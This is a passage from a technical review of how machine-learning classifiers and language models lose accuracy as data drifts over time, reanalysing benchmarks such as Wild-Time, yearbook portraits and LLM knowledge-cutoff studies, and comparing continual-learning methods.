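Their conclusion is right in one sense, since a high past score doesn't indicate a small decay. But past accuracy does predict larger decay, with a correlation of 0.96 across the 21 models. Each extra point of past accuracy goes with about 0.23 points more decay, and therefore about 0.77 points more future accuracy.

The ranking hardly changes either. The top 14 models on past data are also the top 14 on future data, in the same order, and the bottom three keep their places too. Only four models change places, and their past scores are within three points of each other. A developer who chose the small plain network for its low decay would have given up almost 17 points of future accuracy.

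The study doesn't fit an accuracy line, but its published averages are enough to calculate one. The two extremes of robustness discussed most in the paper, the large convolutional network and the small plain network, give a slope of about 0.5 on the probit scale. A least-squares fit to all 21 models gives

Φ⁻¹(future accuracy) = 0.58 × Φ⁻¹(past accuracy) − 0.01,

with an R² of 0.985. This is a new calculation from the paper's table, not a result that it reports. Most models are within a point of the line. The main exception is ConvNeXt, whose future accuracy is 2.4 points above it. The line turns past accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% into 76.8%, 68.4% and 61.6%, so the better models lose more but stay ahead. The intercept is almost zero, as the two-class theory predicts.

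Decay in percentage points is a poor measure of robustness here, because a model with 69% accuracy is only 19 points better than guessing and so has less accuracy to lose. The small plain network keeps about 63% of its advantage over guessing, and the large convolutional network keeps about 68%.

### The averages mix age with amount of data

The line describes the published averages well, but those averages are flawed because they weight the cutoffs differently. The past score counts every cutoff once, while the future score counts early cutoffs many times because they have more later years to test on. The first 30 cutoffs, all before 1940, supply 29% of the past score and half of the future score. The models trained at those cutoffs had the least data, since only about 730 of the 37,921 portraits date from before 1930.

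A hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose a model is trained on the first of three periods, then updated after the second and third. The first version scores 60% in every period, and the later two score 90% in every period. The past score counts each version once, so it is (60 + 90 + 90)/3, or 80%. The future score is (60 + 60 + 90)/3, or 70%, because the first version is tested on two later periods and the second on only one. The measured decay is 10 points, although no version got worse with time. This false decay is larger for networks that benefit more from extra data, which may be much of the reason the convolutional networks appear to age fastest.

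Results for single cutoffs avoid the problem, and Holzinger and Colletti report them for four cutoff years. For models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lose 21.4 points on average, the convolutional networks 16.7 and the residual networks 16.2, which is the reverse of the overall pattern. The 1905 cutoff is useless for comparing models because those trained up to that year had learned almost nothing. Each of the other three cutoffs gives a separate accuracy line, again calculated from the published scores.

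| Trained up to | Years tested | Average gap (years) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 1945–2013 | 35 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 1978 | 1979–2013 | 18 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 2012 | 2013 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

The slope falls as the average gap grows, as the theory of steadily fading differences predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because other things also change from row to row. Unlike the 2012 models, the 1944 models are tested on the 1960s and 1970s, when fashions changed a great deal. If the slope shrank at a constant rate, it would have to shrink by 2.3% a year to match the first row but only 0.5% a year to match the second.

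The past scores are also noisy, because each comes from a single year. The printed scores for 2012 are all consistent with a test set of 38 portraits, which puts the standard error of a 90% score at about five points. A slope of 1.20 at a one-year gap is therefore no reason to think the true slope is above 1.

The fits are looser than the overall R² of 0.985 suggests, and some rankings do reverse between past and later data. With a 1944 cutoff, CLIP leads the large plain network on past data (94.3% to 87.9%) but trails it on later data (69.9% to 74.6%). Still, at each of the three cutoffs, choosing the model with the best past score would have lost at most 1.5 points of future accuracy.

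### Curves that meet and cross

The study's strongest evidence for a reversal at long gaps is a plot of each model's accuracy against years since its cutoff. The convolutional and residual networks start near 90% and fall most steeply. The curves draw together, then cross, and every model ends up close to 50%.

Each point on a curve averages the results for all the cutoffs that have a test year that far ahead. Holzinger and Colletti argue that this makes the result independent of the training period, but the available cutoffs change with the gap. Nearly every cutoff contributes at a gap of one year, but only those before 1930 contribute at 84 years or more, and those models saw a few hundred portraits at most. When trained only on data up to 1905, all 21 models average between 44.7% and 50.7% on later years, so they start out no better than guessing.

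The right-hand end of the curves therefore gives little evidence of how a well-trained model's accuracy changes over time. The medium convolutional network trained on data up to 1944 still averages 81.4% accuracy over the next 69 years. Its accuracy in the last of those years could be much lower, and other models could have overtaken it by then, but the published averages don't show whether either happened.

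### Product reviews and research papers

The study repeats the experiment on two collections of text. In the first, 19 models predict the star rating of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-years. The score is the average squared error, computed separately for each star rating so that the many five-star reviews don't dominate. Twelve models are small networks that take the output of a single frozen language model, RoBERTa, as input. Some process the words in order, and the simplest average them. The other seven are frozen encoders with a simple predictor on top.

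The networks that read words in order have the lowest past errors, at 0.68 for the best recurrent network, but the errors of recurrent networks also grow fastest. They rise by 0.106 to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089 for networks that average the words. The error of the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 rises by only 0.043, but its past error is already 0.806.

Holzinger and Colletti report that the ranking of models inverts at long enough time gaps, but it doesn't invert on average over all gaps. The six models with the lowest past error also have the lowest future error, and a line fitted to the plain errors of all 19 models has a slope of 0.91 and an R² of 0.97 (also calculated from their table). The recurrent networks do worse than the word-averaging networks when trained only on data from the first half of 2014, with an average future error of 1.10 against 0.99. With a training cutoff in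 the first half of 2017, they do better, at 0.79 against 0.82 over the following six and a half years. As with the portraits, the longest gaps involve only the models with the least training data.

In the arXiv experiment, 20 models use titles and abstracts to assign papers from 2000 to 2025 to seven subject areas, a much easier task than Wild-Time's version. The score is AUC averaged over the subjects. The 12 small networks score between about 97% and 98% on past data and lose 2.7 to 3.4 points. The two weakest models, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, start near 92% and lose 6.5 and 7.3 points, so here a lower past score goes with a larger loss.

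Much of that loss may occur because later papers are harder. The best models trained up to 2016 score 98.8% on papers from 2016 and average 96.6% over the next nine years. But the best models trained up to 2024 score 96.5% on papers from 2024, so retraining apparently would not restore the 98.8%. Later papers may be harder partly because three of the seven subjects are machine learning, computer vision and artificial intelligence, which overlap heavily.

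### Accuracy does not always fall year by year

Wild-Time has fewer models but shows results for each test year after one cutoff. Yao and colleagues plotted these results for five training methods. On the satellite images and both hospital tasks, accuracy declines as the test years get further from the training period. On HuffPost and arXiv, the earliest test years also have the best scores. On Yearbook, accuracy goes up and down, and is higher in 1991–1996 than in 1981–1986.

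The hospital tasks have only two test periods, so the published average and worst scores are enough to calculate the other period's score. If the later period was the worse one in every run, ordinary training's AUC for predicting deaths falls from 90.9% to about 80.0% in 2014–2016 and 65.8% in 2017–2019. On the same assumption, its accuracy for predicting readmissions falls from 73.0% to 63.2% and then 59.5%. The second drop is larger than the first for deaths but much smaller for readmissions.

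On HuffPost, the same scores imply that accuracy was at most 73.8% in each of the three test years, compared with 79.4% in the training years and 68.7% in the worst test year. More than half of the eventual drop had therefore occurred by the first test year, and a straight line from the training period to the last year would underestimate how soon accuracy falls.

Accuracy on Yearbook probably rises and falls with how hard the portraits are in each year. Iovine and colleagues traced much of the loss around 1970 to harder data, and the results for individual training cutoffs fit that explanation. A large convolutional network trained up to the test year itself scores 97.1% in 1944, 85.9% in 1978 and 93.2% in 2012. Of the 21 models trained up to 1978, 18 do better on average in later years than in 1978. A developer who saw a model recover like this might think the drift had reversed, when the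 portraits had only become easier to classify.

Yao and colleagues selected datasets partly because they showed gradual decline, so Wild-Time can't show how often decline is gradual. Decline wasn't gradual in *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), which used comments that moderators at a large German newspaper had accepted or rejected between November 2018 and June 2020. Justen and colleagues trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019 and another on an equally large sample from the whole period, with about a third of that sample from the test months. The table shows F1 scores in the test months.

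| Month | Older data only | Sample of whole period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

Both classifiers got worse, so some of the decline comes from harder comments or from old data in both training sets. The gap between their scores is a better sign of staleness. It nearly tripled in March, when COVID-19 brought words such as "Lockdown" and "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks) into the comments, and then stayed at roughly that level. The pandemic widened the gap more than the previous four months had, so a monthly rate of loss estimated over the winter would not have predicted the gap in spring.

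### Loss per year

Luu and colleagues nevertheless summarise each task with a single rate, which they call the temporal degradation score. Let S(t′→t) be the score in period t of a model trained on period t′. They define

D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t),

where the sign is −1 if the training data is older than the test data and +1 if it is newer. They fit a straight line to D against the training period t′, and its slope is the rate for test period t. The final score is the average over test periods.

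Suppose an up-to-date model scores 80 on data from 2017, and the score falls by two points for each year between the training data and the test data, in either direction. Models trained on data from 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 then score 76, 78, 80, 78 and 76. The values of D are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the slope is two points a year. Without the change of sign, the losses before and after 2017 would form a V, and the fitted slope would be zero.

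They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on eight tasks, with the same amount of training data for every period within a task. The table gives the rates for six of them. The correlation measures how well a straight line describes the loss.

| Task | Loss per year | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Political party of a tweet's author | 7.72 | 0.98 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 | 0.85 |
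| Summarising news articles | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Main framing of a news article | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The scores are F1, except for summaries, which are scored by overlap with a reference summary. On the other two tasks, which use scientific papers, models trained on the earliest period scored 15.3 and 13.0 points below up-to-date models on data from the last period.

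The rates vary about thirtyfold, and even two tasks on tweets differ by a factor of eight, so knowing that data comes from Twitter or newspapers is not enough to estimate how fast a model will go out of date. The rates can also be large compared with the differences between models. On the summarisation task, the best three published systems were within one point of each other, so a year of age could matter more than the choice among them.

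The score is less useful for predicting future accuracy because it counts models that are too new for the test data as well as models that are too old. A GPT-2 trained on tweets from 2015 scores 48.4 on tweets from 2020, compared with 78.0 for one trained on 2020 tweets, a loss of 5.9 points a year. A model trained on 2020 tweets scores 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 for one trained on 2015 tweets, a loss of 9.1 points a year. For news publishers, the same comparison between the first and last periods gives losses of 6.0 points a year forwards and 3.8 backwards. The forward losses are about the same for the two tasks, although their official rates are 7.72 and 5.46. Justen and colleagues found an even stronger asymmetry, with losses of up to 0.31 in F1 on later comments and little or none on earlier ones.

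A single rate also can't describe methods whose accuracy declines differently in the short and long run. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured how far the AUC of clinical models fell below that of newly trained ones. Its own method, ADAPT, had the smallest average loss over two years, at 2.57%, compared with 3.47% for the maximin method. Over eight years the order reversed, with 7.65% for ADAPT and 5.16% for maximin. Each loss is relative to a newly trained model using the same method, so these figures don't show that maximin became more accurate than ADAPT.

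### Measuring the slope at each gap

None of these studies fits a separate line relating past to future accuracy at each of several successive time gaps. Miller and colleagues came closest, fitting one line for each of two later periods of satellite images. Both lines fit closely, but two overlapping ranges of time gaps are too few to show a trend.

Most of the data for a better test already exists, because Holzinger and Colletti have published the full matrix from every training run. One could measure the past accuracy of the 21 models trained up to 1970 on several decades of held-out portraits instead of a single year, and plot it separately against their accuracy in each year from 1971 to 2013. Each plot would give a slope, an intercept and an R² at a known gap, from models whose training data stays fixed. Repeating this for other cutoffs would help separate the effect of the gap from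 that of the era. If the slope depends mainly on the gap, testing models with a 1950 cutoff on 1970 portraits should flatten the line about as much as testing models with a 1970 cutoff on 1990 portraits.

Text classification has suitable experiments too. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) paired several text representations with several learning algorithms, trained each combination on each year, and tested it on the other years. It averaged each classifier's scores over all pairs of years with the same gap. Plotting the classifiers against one another at each gap, instead of following each one separately, would give the missing lines.

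In web search, the LongEval competition tests systems from many teams at two time gaps after the training data, which were one and three months in 2023 and five and seven months in 2024. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, describe a third edition that adds scientific search. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Listwise Reranking with Positional Invariance on Temporal Generalizability* (2024) reports that ListT5, a system that reorders search results, beat larger rivals by a wider margin at the longer gap. This could mean that the line changes with the gap or that ListT5 departs from it, and we would need the other systems' scores to tell which.

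Labels are often missing for the most recent years. A team could then use the method of Baek and colleagues, which estimates the line from unlabelled inputs. If the team keeps its old models, it could run them on each new year's inputs and track the estimated slope. The estimate is only trustworthy while the models' rates of agreement still follow a straight line, so the team would also have to check that every year.

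## Do pretrained and larger models hold up better over time?

Most classifiers now start from a pretrained encoder or a large language model. Broad pretraining could slow their loss of accuracy over time, because a model trained on many kinds of text or images may depend less on patterns specific to a few years of training data. But in many benchmarks the pretraining data extends past the dates of the test examples, so a pretrained model can do well on the "future" because its training already covered that period.

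### Larger language models in 2021

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how well language models predict text from after their training data ends. They measured perplexity. If a model gives the i-th of N words the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of all the ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

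They trained two models of the same design, with 287 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on equal amounts of text. The time-stratified model's training text ended in September 2017, while the control model's included text from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, so the control provided a baseline for how well a model could do with training text from the same period.

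| Text | Control | Time-stratified | Increase | Share of control data from the test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews (a larger news collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The increase is largest where the control had the most text from the test years, so part of the difference between the rows comes from the control rather than from how fast the text changes.

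The older model fell further behind over the 24 test months. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, with training data ending at six-month intervals from September 2012 to September 2017. Models whose data ended earlier had higher perplexity on the 2018–2019 documents.

Predictions of proper nouns and numbers went out of date fastest. On 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first use was still in the model's context. A model can therefore make up for some missing knowledge if the task supplies the relevant text.

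A larger model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity, but its disadvantage from old training data grew at about the same rate as the smaller model's. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data beat the larger one trained on old data on both news collections. Two sizes are too few to show that size never affects the rate, but the result shows that a ranking can reverse over time when the models' training data differ in age.

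### Image models that tie on ImageNet

CLIP models learn from images and their captions to judge which text fits which image. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with OpenCLIP models, trained on data up to 2022. The two groups were about equally robust on altered versions of ImageNet, with OpenAI's slightly ahead. OpenAI's models were about 8% behind at matching web images from 2021 and 2022 with their captions.

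Models that score similarly on an older benchmark can therefore differ on later data, but how much depends on the task. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19 and small for images from the photo site Flickr. It was about 1% when models sorted dated web images into ImageNet's categories. The gap was larger for motor vehicles, but the paper gives it as 4% in the main text and 7% in an appendix.

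OpenAI's models did worse on data from 2021–2022 than on data from 2014–2016, while OpenCLIP's models kept their performance. OpenCLIP's training data comes from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied the test captions, but Garg and colleagues saw the same pattern after retraining OpenCLIP models without the test examples. The shared source could still help OpenCLIP, but it should help in every year, which suggests that the difference comes from the dates of the training data.

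Garg and colleagues also compared two filters for selecting training data. Bestpool, which uses existing CLIP models to choose image-caption pairs, favours older pairs. When models were trained on all years together, those using Bestpool were 6% better on standard tests but over 5% worse on dated captions than those using a simpler filter. When models were trained year by year, Bestpool was ahead on later captions too, by 57.1% to 47.6%, so it is uncertain whether the simpler filter is better for newer data.

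The year-by-year models also give some evidence about scale. Garg and colleagues kept the network design fixed and increased the training data and computation. The large scale used about 9 times the medium budget, and the largest used about 90 times. They tested each year's model from 2016 to 2022 on classifying images from the same year and later years into ImageNet categories.

| Scale | Same year | Later years | Drop (points) | Drop (probit) |
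|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 14.7% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| Large | 38.3% | 34.4% | 3.9 | 0.10 |
| Extra large | 56.7% | 54.3% | 2.4 | 0.06 |

The drop is smaller for larger models, especially on the probit scale (calculated here from the published averages). But as in the yearbook study by Holzinger and Colletti, the early versions, which had the least training, count for more in the later-year average. This exaggerates the drop for the smaller models if they were still improving quickly with each year's training. Also, only the extra-large models used the Bestpool filter.

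### Language models before and after their cutoff

A language model's cutoff is the date its pretraining data ends. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used GPT models to turn daily news from 2020 to 2024 into 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions. Each question is phrased as a prediction, such as which player will go on the New York Mets' injured list before a certain game. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in per cent for six of the eight models.

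| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-2-7B | unknown | 55.3 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.3 |

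All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what current models can do. For the five models with known cutoffs, the yearly decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons. GPT-4's yearly decline rose from 4.2% before the cutoff to 18.5% after it on multiple-choice questions, but fell from 5.8% to 2.0% on true-or-false questions.

A line fitted to all eight models' 2020 and 2024 multiple-choice scores has a slope of 0.53 on the probit scale and an R² of 0.88 (calculated here from the published table). The R² depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, which stayed first and second. But GPT-4's lead over Qwen-2-7B shrank from 15 points to 2.

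The two scores measure different abilities, so their relationship is not an ordinary accuracy line. A model can recall answers about events before its cutoff but has to forecast later ones. The models also have different cutoff dates.

Later questions may also be harder. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the news article containing the answer, accuracy approached 90% but still declined over time for most models. They attribute this decline to outdated internal representations, but harder articles or questions would have the same effect, and the study has no oracle to separate the two explanations. Refusals add to the decline because they count as errors. Mixtral-8x7B's true-or-false accuracy fell to 36% in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing, as it refused to answer more often.

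A drop at the cutoff can also come from an inflated past score, because accuracy on older questions is not held-out accuracy if the pretraining data contains them or their source text. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from mathematics and physics papers dated May 2023 to June 2025. Eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. When three of the models instead filled in words blanked out of the abstracts of 400 of the papers, they scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff.

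The same thing happened with LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems dated after their training cutoffs, but the clear drop disappeared when Zhang and colleagues reworded the problems and kept the solutions. Since the dates were the same in both versions, the original drop was probably due more to the models' familiarity with the wording of older problems than to new kinds of problem.

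The ranking of models is also stable in the physics results. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places after the cutoff, and each pair had been less than a point apart. Each model has its own cutoff, though, so the past and future scores do not cover exactly the same questions for every model.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on functions from 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Scores were nearly flat across versions for functions that never changed, but fell towards the newest versions for functions that developers had added, removed or altered. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, the larger ones scored higher, but all three declined at almost the same rate. This matches the 2021 result from *Mind the Gap*, although the largest Qwen3.5 model has almost 900 times as many parameters as the larger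 model in that paper.

The accuracy gap between stable and changing functions was smaller for newer models. When asked to name the PyTorch function that fits a description, GPT-5.1 scored 29 points lower on changing functions than on stable ones. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the gap was 8 points. Newer models usually have newer training data, which could explain the smaller gap even if their accuracy decays just as fast.

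Distance from the cutoff did not explain the decline in Cipollone and colleagues' results. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) likewise found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as medical guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a guideline or a software version for years after it appears, so pretraining data contains less about those from the last years before the cutoff.

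A model's knowledge cutoff can be unclear. For the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic states a cutoff of April 2024, but asking the model returned September 2022. *LLMLagBench* (2025) detected two breaks in the model's knowledge, in September 2023 and March 2024. Comparing accuracy before and after a single official cutoff can therefore count some poorly covered months as "past".

### Pretraining on the benchmark's future

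A time split usually controls only the dates of the labelled examples, but the pretraining date can also matter a lot. Lazaridou and colleagues pretrained models on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019, then fine-tuned all of them on questions about who held government posts in 2011. They tested the models on 438 questions about office-holders in 2019. The labelled data was eight years old in every case, but models with more recent pretraining were far more accurate. Someone who checked only the dates of the labelled data might conclude that the recently pretrained models lose little accuracy over time.

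The effect did not appear on a task that supplies the answer. When the questions came with a 2009 news article, a model pretrained on data up to the end of 2008 and one pretrained on data up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47. These cutoffs are only one year apart, so the result doesn't rule out an effect over longer gaps.

Two of the main Wild-Time tasks may have the same problem. The labelled HuffPost headlines stop in 2015 and the labelled arXiv paper titles in 2016, but DistilBERT, the pretrained model used for both tasks, dates from 2019. Its pretraining text may include names and research terms from the test years. The published drops in accuracy on these tasks could therefore be smaller than they would be for a model whose data all came from before the split. The standard yearbook network has no pretraining, so its drop doesn't have this bias.

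Encoders such as CLIP and DINOv3 were probably pretrained on photographs from every decade of the yearbooks, so a small drop in accuracy would not by itself be evidence of robustness. Training on photographs from later decades doesn't guarantee a small drop either, since these encoders still lost accuracy in Holzinger and Colletti's study.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that fine-tuning can reduce the effects of the pretraining data's age but not eliminate them, so a recent encoder fine-tuned on old examples is still influenced by the later text it was pretrained on. This leakage should help most with covariate drift, since later text shows how people use new names and terms. It should help less when the labelling rule changes, unless the pretraining data also contains examples of the new rule.

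### Matching the dates

A clean test uses pretraining data that ends when the labelled data ends. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues ran such a test on records from Stanford's hospitals in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023). They pretrained a network on 2009–2012 records to predict each patient's medical codes for the next day. They then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output, using admissions from the same years. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier directly on the codes in each record.

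The table shows how many points of AUC each method lost between held-out patients from 2009–2012 and later patients.

| Outcome | Later period | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of a week or more | average over 2013–2021 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3 | 4.4 |

This is better evidence for pretraining than a small drop in a recent encoder's performance, because the pretraining data contained nothing from the test years. The pretrained method did lose more on readmission. On the other three outcomes, including death in hospital, it had the higher AUC in both the past and the later years, so a developer who chose by past AUC would have picked the method that also did better later.

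Pretraining may not be the only cause of the difference. The network also received the broader categories each medical code belongs to, which the simpler method apparently did not. So even a new code might belong to a familiar category. The study covers only one hospital system.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues enlarged the pretraining set from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million. Their transformer model performed better, but the larger sets also included data from later years, up to 2019 instead of 2012. The test patients were from 2020 and 2021, so this isn't leakage, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not separate the benefit of more data from that of newer data.

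To measure leakage directly, researchers could keep the labelled data fixed and change only the pretraining cutoff. Here are invented results for a classifier whose labelled examples end in 2016:

| Starting point | Accuracy on held-out 2016 data | Accuracy on 2020 data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Pretraining up to 2016 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| Pretraining up to 2022 | 80% | 76% | 4 |

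Pretraining reduces the drop by three points, and text from after 2016 reduces it by another five. If a study included only the first and last rows, all eight points would look like robustness. The two encoders must have the same design and be pretrained on equal amounts of text from the same kinds of source, with no test examples in either pretraining set. Repeating the test with many encoders at each cutoff would also show whether the accuracy line changes.

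Several groups have built language models with strict training-data cutoffs, mainly so that economists can test forecasts on past data using a model that wasn't trained on what happened next. *DatedGPT* (2026) applies yearly cutoffs to both pretraining and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model whose data ends in 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. It proposes estimating leakage by comparing such models with unrestricted ones of similar size, but the unrestricted models may also do better because they have more or better training data.

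Leakage does not always give a large advantage. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used language models to turn text into numerical features for choosing investments. Portfolios based on models with strict data cutoffs performed nearly as well as those based on models trained on later data.

A suitable set of models already exists for the Wild-Time text tasks. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Its developers trained each model from scratch on news and on Wikipedia pages as they stood before the cutoff, since the current version of an old page may contain recent facts. Researchers could fine-tune the 2015 and 2022 models on the same HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015, then compare their accuracy on headlines from 2016 to 2018. If the 2022 model's advantage is larger on these later headlines than on held-out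 headlines from the training years, the difference would be an estimate of how much of the decay leakage hides.

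## Does updating the model over time close the gap?

A team can respond to drift by changing how it trains on the data it already has, for instance by going through the years in order so that the newest examples have the most influence. It can also keep updating the model with new data after putting it into use. Yao and colleagues tested the first approach with Eval-Fix, Wild-Time's single-split procedure, and the second with Eval-Stream, which updates the model before each round of tests.

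### Four ways to train in date order

Sequential fine-tuning is the simplest form of continual learning. The model trains on the first period, then continues from the same weights on the second, and so on. Nothing protects what it learned earlier, so it may forget. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* measured this forgetting in a small language model trained month by month to predict a politician's party from a tweet. Its score on each year's tweets peaked at the end of that year and then gradually fell.

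Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier periods. On each new period it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum over all weights i of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the previous period, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability that the model gives the correct label, as weight i changes (the Fisher information). With λ = 0.5, the value for most Wild-Time tasks, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.25 to the loss if F is 100 and only 0.0025 if F is 1. The model therefore learns new material mainly by changing weights that it hardly used before.

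Synaptic intelligence (SI) has a penalty of the same form but estimates each weight's importance during training. It adds up how much changes to the weight have reduced the loss, then divides that sum by roughly the square of the weight's total change.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) stores past examples instead, 1,000 of them in Wild-Time. Before each update it computes two gradients, g on the new data and r on a sample of the stored examples. If g·r is negative, a step that helps on the new data would hurt on the stored examples, so A-GEM replaces g with

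g − (g·r / r·r) × r.

This removes the part of the step that conflicts with the stored examples. For example, if g is (1, 0) and r is (−1, 1), the corrected gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and a step using it leaves the loss on the stored examples unchanged to a first approximation.

EWC, SI and A-GEM all protect a model's accuracy on old data, but Wild-Time measures accuracy on future data. Retaining what the model learned from 2008 data, for example, helps only if later examples resemble those from 2008.

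### Looking for features that stay stable

Another group of methods tries to learn features that work in every period. Yao and colleagues divide the training years into overlapping windows and treat each window as a separate dataset. Seven years, for example, give five three-year windows. CORAL-T penalises differences between windows in the mean and covariance of the features. IRM-T looks for features on which one final classifier works well in every window, and GroupDRO-T minimises the loss in the worst window. Yao and colleagues also include mixup and LISA in this group, although neither uses the windows. LISA blends only pairs of examples with the same label.

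The other three methods tested were SimCLR and SwaV, which first learn image features without labels, and SWA (stochastic weight averaging), which averages the weights from several points in one training run.

### No method wins on every task

The table gives future scores under Eval-Fix, in per cent. "Best invariant" is the highest score among the five methods that look for stable features.

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv | Readmission | Mortality (AUC) |
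|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 | 54.1 | 70.4 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 69.6 | 50.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 70.5 | 50.2 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 70.2 | 50.3 | 64.0 | 61.8 |
| Best invariant | 83.7 (LISA) | 53.7 (mixup) | 71.2 (mixup) | 47.8 (LISA) | 58.8 (mixup) | 78.0 (CORAL-T) |
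| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 44.4 | 59.9 | 69.5 |

Five different methods each come first on at least one task, and the scores support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that no method is consistently more robust than ordinary training. They also write that the continual methods do worse than the invariant ones on every task except Yearbook, but in their table all four continual methods beat all five invariant ones on arXiv and readmission.

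EWC has the best future accuracy on the readmission task, at 66.4%, but it very probably learned to give every patient the same answer. That score and its past accuracy of 77.8% are almost exactly what Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad got by always predicting the more common outcome. EWC's future accuracy also varied by only 0.09 points between runs, compared with 3.45 for ordinary training.

On mortality, the continual methods score about ten points below ordinary training, but ordinary training's score varies so much between runs that the true difference could be much smaller. The arXiv and FMoW-Time results are more reliable. Yao and colleagues repeated them with other networks, and fine-tuning beat ordinary training on arXiv by 3.5 points with BERT and 4.5 with ALBERT, a smaller variant, but scored about seven points lower than ordinary training on FMoW-Time with two residual networks.

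On both tasks, training in date order matters, but protecting old knowledge with EWC, SI or A-GEM adds almost nothing over plain fine-tuning.

### When recent data helps

On arXiv, fine-tuning in date order loses only 1.1 points of accuracy between past and future titles, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training. The drop is smaller partly because fine-tuning is less accurate on past titles (51.4% against 53.8%), but it is also 4.4 points more accurate on future titles. Adding future titles to the training data raised ordinary training's score by 6.2 points, so fine-tuning in date order achieves about 70% of that gain without any future data.

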